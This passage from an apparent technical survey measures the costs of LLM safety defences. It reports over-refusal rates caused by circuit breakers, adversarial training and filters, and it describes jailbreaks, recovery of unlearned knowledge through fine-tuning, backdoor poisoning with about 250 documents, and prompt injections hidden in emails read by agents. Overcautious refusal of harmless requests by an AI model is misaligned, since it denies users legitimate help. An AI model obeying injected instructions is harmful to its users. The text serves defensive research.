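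On Mistral 7B, circuit breakers cut the average success rate across nine kinds of attack and plain harmful requests from 77% to 10%, compared with 32% for a Mistral model trained with R2D2. Circuit breakers lowered the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversational answers out of ten, from 7.60 to 7.53, while the R2D2 model scored 6.00. These were very good results for 2024, but attackers who later designed methods specifically for circuit breakers succeeded much more often.

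Over-refusal rose more than the benchmark scores suggest. Zou and colleagues measured it on WildChat, a collection of real user requests. Refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 8B. For a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day, the Llama increase would mean 400,000 more refusals a day. They had used XSTest in training, so the WildChat figures are weak evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar requests near the boundary between safe and harmful. *X-Boundary* (2025) found that models treat the representations of safe requests as harmful when they lie close to those of harmful requests, unless training explicitly separates the two.

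Zou and colleagues also tested a small classifier that reads the model's activations and stops harmful answers, without changing the model's weights. On Mistral, it cut average attack success in five tests from 81% to 14%, compared with 11% for circuit breakers, with nearly the same refusal rate on WildChat. The comparison favors the classifier because none of the attacks were designed to fool it, but the results suggest that a developer could get much of the protection without retraining.

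### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong began by studying how models depend on a "refusal direction", which is a model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations of Llama 3 8B raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 2.5% to 92%. All six kinds of jailbreak in the study also weakened the model's activity along this direction. Coalson and Hong call such models "fail-open" because losing one component disables the whole safeguard.

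Their training makes refusal redundant. The program finds a refusal direction, removes it from the activations, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it. It then looks for the direction that the model now uses, removes both, and trains again, for ten rounds in all. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the program replaces each activation $h$ with

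$$h-QQ^\top h$$

This defence makes this change only on harmful prompts during training, and users receive an ordinary model. Coalson and Hong compared the result with four other trained defences on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Augmented refusal training teaches a model to break off a harmful answer and refuse, and DeepRefusal removes one refusal direction during training.

| Defence | Forward and backward passes per update | Average attack success | XSTest prompts refused | Alpaca prompts refused | MT-Bench |
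|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.4% | 8% | 2% | 6.6 |
| Augmented refusal training | 1 of each | 11.1% | 41% | 3% | 4.9 |
| CAT | 11 of each | 4.5% | 54% | 5% | 5.6 |
| LAT | 11 of each | 2.1% | 39% | 6% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 1 of each | 3.3% | 40% | 6% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed alignment | about 2 of each | 1.6% | 20% | 3% | 6.3 |

Fail-closed alignment has the best balance in the table, but it made models refuse more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Coalson and Hong report average compliance with harmless prompts of 88.5%, which combines 97.5% on ordinary instructions with about 80% on XSTest, which tests these near-boundary prompts. The refusal rate on XSTest was therefore about one in five, up from one in 13. The change varied widely between models, with refusals rising from 0% to 24% on Gemma 2 9B and falling from 6% to 4% on Qwen2.5-14B.

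Each of these XSTest figures comes from only 50 prompts, and the training data for fail-closed alignment included the other 200 in the collection. The published recipes for CAT and LAT use ordinary conversations instead. Some of fail-closed alignment's advantage may therefore come from training on similar prompts rather than from redundant refusal. A fairer comparison would use the same harmless training data for every method and test them all on a different collection.

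The method had a lower attack success rate than LAT, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Attackers who could write the opening words of Llama 3 8B's answer still succeeded more than 80% of the time. The study did not include reasoning models, which may refuse by a different mechanism.

Coalson and Hong estimate that their research took 5,200 hours of processor time, with about 6% used to train models and 80% to generate attacks to test them. A developer who wants evidence that a defence works may therefore need more computing time for testing than for training.

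### Covering more kinds of attack

A model that resists elaborate attack strings may still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this to the training data. Adversarial training finds the worst small change to each example, but a few thousand examples cover very little of what people can write. Schmidt and colleagues proved a similar result for simple classifiers, which need more data to be robust than to be accurate.

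Hu and colleagues generated more examples with a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing prompt when given the answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they produced 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were training. They then ran CAT on those prompts. A count of training passes leaves out the work of generating and grading 100,000 prompts before training begins.

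Chen, Wang and colleagues trained models against varied changes to their activations. Their program learns many changes at once and favours sets that produce different kinds of harmful behaviour, such as role-play or code. On Llama 3 8B, an attack that disguises requests as code scored 22 out of 100 for harmfulness against the original model, 19 after LAT and 8 after the new training.

The new method also caused less over-refusal than LAT, but more than no defence at all:

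| Model | OR-Bench refusals, undefended | LAT | Method of Hu and colleagues | Method of Chen, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.6% | 21.5% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Even the lowest rate for each model is about two to three times the undefended rate, although Chen, Wang and colleagues included 1,000 other OR-Bench prompts in their training data. Their method reduced average accuracy on standard tests by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points.

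### The safety tax on reasoning models

Safety training can also weaken a reasoning model's ability to reason. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary model on worked solutions to hard problems, improving its reasoning but weakening its safety. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets, each pairing 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. The refusals in SafeChain come after long reasoning, while those in DirectRefusal all follow the same short, fixed piece of reasoning.

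| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then fine-tuned on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training took only 10 minutes on eight H200 processors for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain, but the loss of accuracy was large. DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than before it was trained to reason, perhaps because training on the fixed text led it to stop reasoning early on every question. Losing accuracy did not always make a model safer. On LIMO, another reasoning model, SafeChain cut accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 49% to 41%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

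Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They trained only on harmful questions, with no term to preserve utility, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero. Coalson and Hong's results suggest that this is the most damaging choice. The 31-point loss is a good reason to avoid such a crude method, but it is not a reliable estimate of what a careful developer would lose.

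Huang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a smaller DeepSeek model on SafeChain, whose examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, lowered accuracy by only one point, though it also reduced harmful behaviour less. They suggest that a model loses less accuracy when the training text resembles its own. Coalson and Hong found a similar effect in ordinary models. Training a model on its own answers gave 47% lower attack success and 6% higher compliance with harmless prompts than training it on another model's answers.

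Several later methods try to avoid the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects safety examples of moderate difficulty and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies reduced the tax, but a slight one remained.

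*SAVeR²* defines the tax as the fall in reasoning performance caused by safety training, or zero if performance does not fall. A model could therefore have a tax of zero and still refuse far more harmless requests than before. Huang and colleagues likewise measured only reasoning accuracy and harmful answers, so their results do not show how much over-refusal the two datasets caused.

### Testing claims of low cost

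Papers in 2026 often report that a defence has "minimal" effects on utility. The strength of that claim depends on which legitimate tasks the researchers measured, and whether any of them resembled harmful requests. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), for example, trains a model to give a jailbroken request the same refusal it gives the plain one. Its jailbreak test uses 100 harmful prompts, so it does not measure whether the model also refuses harmless requests with similar framing.

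*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes over-refusal after safety training to harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks because they use role-play or hypothetical scenarios. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time on such prompts. If refusals were random, four attempts would produce at least one answer for 99.9% of the prompts. The actual figure was 91%, so the model refused all four times on the other 9%. To reduce these refusals, the paper adds harmless prompts of this kind to the training data, paired with answers the model gave when it did not refuse.

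Defences that cause few refusals on standard tests can still make models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences that add text to the prompt caused refusals on fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, which tests for this problem.

XSTest is becoming too easy. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models consistently refused no more than 2.8% of its safe prompts, but between 15% and 45% of those in the newer FalseReject collection. A good XSTest score is therefore weaker evidence that a new model rarely refuses safe prompts than it was for Llama 2.

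Researchers also have to separate the effects of training from those of filters. On a hard subset of OR-Bench, a filter blocked 17.4% of harmless prompts to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the filter, and retraining the model would not remove that share.

### Why images multiply the cost

When a model accepts images, an attacker can upload one with slightly altered pixels. Training against this requires searching for a new attack on each image, and every step of the search runs through both the image encoder, which converts the picture into embeddings, and the language model. With ten steps per search, training takes about eleven times as many passes as usual. Each pass also takes longer, because one image can become hundreds of tokens. Text attacks require a separate search, and an attacker can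 combine image and text attacks.

Developers may also have to train twice, first the image encoder and then the model that uses it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested adversarial training on a model with an ordinary image encoder. The model's average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its accuracy on questions about images from 54.5% to 36.5%, yet strong attacks still reduced both to zero. With an encoder that had already gone through robust training, the caption score fell only from 96.1 to 92.1 and accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. But the total loss is about twice as large when measured from the ordinary-encoder model before adversarial training, and training the robust encoder adds its own cost.

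*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that robustness and ordinary accuracy depend partly on different layers, and that a lightweight adjustment based on this finding preserves most of both. Circuit breakers are another way to avoid the search over images. Zou and colleagues used them on a model that reads images and cut its compliance with harmful requests under an image attack by 84%, while scores on two tests of image understanding stayed within 0.5%. That protection covers only harmful answers, so it does not extend to attacks that make the model misread a road sign or an invoice.

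## Experiments that limit what a model learns or remembers

A model that has learned to refuse a request may still have the knowledge to fulfil it, and a new jailbreak can bring that knowledge out. The risk is greater with open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them until they stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous or private material out of a model, or to remove it afterwards. The main drawback is that the model then lacks knowledge that some people need for legitimate work.

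### Filtering text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about virology, laboratory techniques and similar subjects. The questions are harmless in themselves and serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

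The full filter has two stages. A keyword search first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and a small classifier then judges the content of those documents. The search flagged 8% to 9% of documents. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. That percentage would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because training would take more computation while the classifier's work would stay the same.

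The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keyword search flagged. This probably removed a lot of harmless text, because in the last phase of training the classifier would have kept nearly half of what the keyword search deleted. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

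The general tests left out the related subjects of virology and medical genomics because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of WMDP-Bio that does not show the answer options together. Some of those questions concern viral vectors, so researchers who use these vectors in gene therapy would lose useful knowledge too.

The benefit is that the knowledge is hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored the knowledge in models protected by circuit breakers, but not in the filtered models.

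The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. Obtaining suitable text may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create. That expense would deter a casual attacker more than a well-funded one.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. A company that hosts its own model could benefit from this weakness by giving only approved scientists access to a database of the missing material.

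### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking skill has proved harder to filter out than facts about viruses. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training expanded, although Moonshot had not tried to teach it this. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

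Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the filtering. For each task, the models had three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into a working attack. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the new skill in place. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%. The unfiltered version gained 57 points over K3, and the released model kept 48 of them. The test may understate the effect on harder tasks, because the unfiltered version was already close to the maximum score.

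Moonshot's late start is part of the explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the company could not remove what K3 had already learned. The skill is also more diffuse, because writing an exploit depends largely on reading code, debugging and trying again after a failure, which ordinary programming tasks teach. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. They point to other experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack.

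Moonshot wanted only to ensure that its open weights did not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score on the same test from above the 85.7% scored by DeepSeek's rival open model to below it. K3.1 Pro still has considerable capability. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level.

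Defenders need many of the same skills, because a working exploit shows which flaws are urgent. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect old, neglected software. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restrictions can favour attackers, who can fine-tune an open model to restore what its developer removed. A small organisation that only wants its code checked is less likely to fine-tune a model.

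Moonshot's comparison measured attacks, not the ability to find and fix flaws, so it does not show how much defenders lost. If that ability fell about as much as the ability to attack, the loss would be real but limited. Removing more would hinder attackers more, but would probably also require cutting general programming material, which far more customers use.

### Unlearning after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make a finished model forget unwanted text. The simplest method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make that text less likely. Without a limit, this soon damages the model's general language ability, so most methods train on two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain.

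Li, Pan and colleagues, who created WMDP in 2024, introduced a method called RMU that scrambles the model's activations on the text to be forgotten. It minimises

$$\|h_{\text{new}}(x_f)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\|h_{\text{new}}(x_r)-h_{\text{orig}}(x_r)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the activation in a chosen layer, $x_f$ is text to forget, $x_r$ is text to retain and $u$ is a random direction. The number $c$ sets how far the activations move, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects everything else. Circuit breakers have a similar two-part objective.

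On Zephyr 7B, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, the broad exam, fell by only one point overall, but it fell sharply on questions about virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forgotten material. The method cannot cleanly separate dangerous from legitimate knowledge when both depend on the same facts.

Much of the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove stays in the model. Łucki, Wei and colleagues showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could recover most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. An attacker using this method would not need any dangerous text.

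Fine-tuning a model on a subject it was made to forget might teach it the subject again, so a good test of unlearning has to rule that out. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information must have remained in the weights.

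Unlearning is therefore a weak safeguard for open-weight models. It is more useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because users cannot fine-tune the model at will. The company still has to retest the model after each round of its own fine-tuning, since harmless training can bring the removed knowledge back.

### Erasing concepts from image generators

Many image generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise and, over many steps, predict which part of it to remove until a picture emerges. The words of the prompt influence each prediction. To erase a concept $c$, such as nudity or an artist's style, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned a model to match the target

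$$\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(x_t)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(x_t)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's prediction for a noisy picture $x_t$, with or without the concept in the prompt. The bracket is the difference between these two predictions. Subtracting it teaches the model to steer away from the concept whenever the prompt names it, and a larger $\eta$ steers it further. The original model supplies the targets, so the method needs no new pictures.

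How much erasing a concept damages other images depends largely on which weights are changed. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues changed only the layers that connect words to the image, which limits the effect on other styles. To erase nudity, they changed the other layers, because nudity can appear even when the prompt does not mention it. This removes the concept more widely but interferes more with unrelated images. An average quality score can hide the harm because it combines a few badly affected subjects, such as people or similar artists, with many that the erasure does not affect.

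Erased concepts can also be recovered from image models. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested seven erasure methods and found that none had fully removed its target. Without changing the altered models' weights, they searched for artificial word embeddings that made each model produce the concept again. This search requires access to the model's internals, so it threatens published models more than hosted ones. The results show that the methods had mainly broken the link between a word and an image that the model could still produce.

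### Differential privacy

Extraction attacks aim at private text that a model memorised, and a developer can't list every such text in advance. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single training example can affect the model. A training method $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of possible models $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

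The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon, here a measure of privacy, not the size of an attack) limits how much one training example can change the probability of any outcome. The parameter $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases outside that limit. Smaller values give more privacy. At $\varepsilon=2$, one example can change a probability by a factor of at most about 7.4. Someone who was 50% sure that a text was in the training data could become at most about 88% sure by studying the model.

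Developers usually achieve this by changing how they calculate each update to the weights. In ordinary training, the program averages the gradients of a batch of examples. In private training, it first shrinks any gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a limit $C$, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

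Gradient clipping keeps any single example from dominating an update, and the added noise hides the influence that remains. Both steps discard information. Unusual examples often have large gradients, so clipping reduces the influence of examples that contain rare facts.

The noise left in the average has a standard deviation of $\sigma C/B$ for each weight, where $B$ is the batch size. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the useful part of the average gradient for one weight is 0.0001:

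| Batch size $B$ | Noise multiplier $\sigma$ | Noise in the average | Useful signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.000006 | 17 |

In the first row, the noise is much larger than the signal. A developer can reduce $\sigma$, but this quickly destroys the privacy guarantee. In a small experiment in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), lowering $\sigma$ from 1.0 to 0.1 raised $\varepsilon$ from 6 to 1,311. The developer can instead make the batch 100 times larger, which takes 100 times as much computation per update. The larger batch also uses each example more often, so the developer may need a little more noise, fewer updates or more data to keep the same $\varepsilon$.

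### What VaultGemma lost

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that was then the largest open-weight model trained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports settings of $\varepsilon=2$, $\sigma=0.614$ and an average batch of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. Over 100,000 updates, the model processed 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the dataset. Google trained the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size on 2 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. To make such large batches feasible, Google trained VaultGemma on short sequences, which limits how much text it can handle at once.

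The privacy worked as intended in a memorisation test. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It detected no memorised text, while every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some. But the model was much weaker than Gemma 3 and closer to GPT-2, a model from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
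|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The loss was smallest on social situations and largest on trivia. This fits the mechanism, because a model can learn how people behave from many examples, while a particular fact may appear in only a few.

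Ramesh and colleagues later asked these models to write encyclopaedia articles and measured what share of the factual claims in them the real Wikipedia article supported. They also tested Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters.

| Subject of the articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
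| Science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Random older articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma scored below both ordinary Gemma models on every subject. On science it did no better than GPT-2, even though these articles were written after GPT-2's release and were probably in VaultGemma's training data. Neither comparison with the Gemma models completely isolates the effect of privacy, because Gemma 3 has a newer training recipe and Gemma 2 is larger.

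A more controlled experiment had a similar result. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned one model, GPT-J 6B, on new Wikipedia articles with different levels of privacy. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the model's claims were supported without privacy, 33.8% at $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon=8$. The last figure is slightly below the model's 32.9% before fine-tuning, though the difference may be due to chance.

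The private models wrote false statements in place of facts they had failed to learn. They spread their predictions over more possible next words, which made wrong answers more likely. For a hospital, a false statement may be worse than an admission of ignorance. Perplexity, the usual measure of quality in this field, can fail to reflect this problem. The private models often had better perplexity on the science articles than the ordinary model but still made more errors.

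Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts to find out how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. Without noise, a pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes. At $\varepsilon=30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At $\varepsilon=13$ or below, the model learned none of them. These thresholds cannot apply directly to VaultGemma, which learned some facts at $\varepsilon=2$ because its dataset and batches were much larger. They are more relevant to a company fine-tuning a model privately on a few thousand of its own records.

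VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to a single sequence, not to a person or a fact. Google's data could include the same document up to seven times, and the standard rule for seven copies multiplies $\varepsilon$ by seven, which raises the factor of 7.4 to more than a million. The memorisation test suggests that actual leakage is far lower, but the formal guarantee is weak for anyone whose details appear on many pages.

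### Poisoned data at the scale of the web

The same arithmetic explains why differential privacy is a poor defence against poisoning, although it limits the influence of each example. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents could plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models needed no more poison, even though they were trained on far more clean text. At $\varepsilon=2$ per document, the guarantee for 250 documents combined allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of $e^{500}$, which is too loose a bound to guarantee any protection.

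Screening takes comparatively little computation, but it works only if the developer knows what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues limited the computation their filter needed by sending less than a tenth of the documents to a classifier. Poisoned text need not contain any suspicious keyword, so a classifier might have to process every document. Scaling up their figure suggests that this would take about 10% of the training computation for a model the size of theirs, and proportionally less for larger models.

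False positives matter less here than in a filter on user requests. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of a billion documents, the developer can delete those million harmless documents and barely notice, unless they are concentrated in a rare language or subject. Having people review them would be far more expensive. Missed poison is the harder problem, since an attacker may need only a few hundred documents. Checking downloads against published hashes does not help if the pages were already poisoned when the hashes were recorded, and it discards pages that their owners have legitimately updated since.

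Certified training offers a guarantee without having to recognise the poison. In a method by Levine and Feizi (2020), called deep partition aggregation, the developer divides the data into $k$ separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. One poisoned example can affect only one model. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, then, leaving ties aside, the result is safe against any number of poisoned examples below

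$$\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

On CIFAR-10, this certified at least half of the test images against nine inserted training images, in a collection of 50,000.

To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need the winning answer to lead by more than 500 votes, which requires more than 500 models. If 1,000 models divided 15 trillion tokens of text equally, each would learn from only 15 billion and be far less capable than a model trained on everything. Training all 1,000 could take no more computation than training one model of the same size on all the text, but every request would have to run through all of them. Voting also suits image labels better than written answers, because two good answers rarely match word for word.

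## Experiments with agents that read untrusted content

An agent works in a loop. The model picks a tool, such as an email search. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then picks its next step. A stranger's email therefore reaches the model in the same prompt as the user's request, and an instruction hidden in the email can influence every later step. An agent can't ignore everything it reads, because users often want it to act on some of it. Someone who asks an agent to pay a bill, for example, expects it to take the amount and account number from the bill.

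### How AgentDojo measures the cost

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test that researchers still use widely. It contains 97 user tasks in a simulated office suite, bank, travel agency and workplace chat service (Slack). Each of its 629 attack cases pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, such as emailing a security code to a stranger, and hides instructions for that goal in content the agent would read. A program checks the final state of the mailbox or bank account, so the test does not rely on a judge model that an injection could also fool.

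AgentDojo reports benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. If benign utility falls when a defence is added, the drop is the share of tasks lost because of that defence.

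The first results, for OpenAI's GPT-4o, showed that a defence can raise or lower utility:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 50.0% | 48% to 58% in different runs |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | about 8% |

The detector was a small classifier that stopped the agent whenever it flagged a tool's output. *The Price of Safety* (2026) attributes the fall in utility to the detector's false positives. A single run on 97 tasks has a margin of error of up to ten points, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

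### Marking and repeating text

Spotlighting marks outside content so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes a simple version that puts symbols before and after the content, and a stronger one, datamarking, that repeats a marker throughout it. The developer's instructions explain the marks in both versions. Prompt sandwiching leaves the content unchanged and repeats the user's request after each tool result, as in the AgentDojo table.

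Google tested Gemini with a version of datamarking that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this defense works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text, and it mostly preserved the quality of summaries. An English token averages about four characters, so the markers alone would increase the email's token count by about half.

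Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested spotlighting and a reminder of the user's request on 57 AgentDojo tasks. Each cell gives benign utility, then the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack:

| Model | No defence | Reminder | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 58.6% | 68.4% / 39.3% | 59.6% / 51.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% / 6.9% | 80.7% / 0.8% | 70.2% / 3.1% |
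| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 50.4% | 63.2% / 45.0% | 64.9% / 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% / 22.6% | 89.5% / 4.9% | 75.4% / 13.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 0.3% | 68.4% / 0.0% | 70.2% / 0.0% |

The reminder had almost no effect on how many tasks the models completed, and it worked best on models that already resisted most attacks. Spotlighting gave less protection and sometimes reduced task completion more. DeepSeek's entire loss came from the banking tasks, where it completed 7 of 16 instead of 15.

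Damaged data could explain such a loss. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) traced one failed task to spotlighting, which had added a marker to the file number "3". The agent passed the marked number to the file tool, which found no such file. When they exempted file numbers from marking, the task succeeded. Stray symbols do less harm in a summary than in a file number or bank account number, which has to be exact.

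### Training models to rank instructions

A developer can instead train the model to give some sources more authority than others. In the instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers described in 2024, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text from tools. StruQ, from the same year, puts untrusted data in a separate type of message and trains the model to ignore any instructions in it. SecAlign uses the same separation but trains on pairs of answers.

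To make an example for SecAlign, the developer takes an ordinary request with some data and inserts an unrelated instruction into the data. The preferred answer responds to the real request and the rejected answer to the inserted one. Training then minimises

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r_w$ is the probability that the model in training gives the preferred answer, divided by the probability that the original model gives it. $r_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the original did, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the original.

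SecAlign's designers had reported a negligible loss of utility. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, then applied it to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested it as an agent:

| Version of Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDojo attack success | Web-navigation utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.8% | 14.7% | 62.2% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 45.9% |
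| Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% | 59.5% |

SecAlign's model got a perfect security score because it did almost nothing. Its training examples always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model returned an empty answer. Meta-SecAlign instead places about half the injections at the beginning and uses the original model's answers as training examples. Both changes were necessary, since utility was only 15.5% with either one alone.

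The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is unusual. The original Llama often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in a loop, and the training happened to fix both problems. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered AgentDojo utility by one to two points. On the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6% and attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

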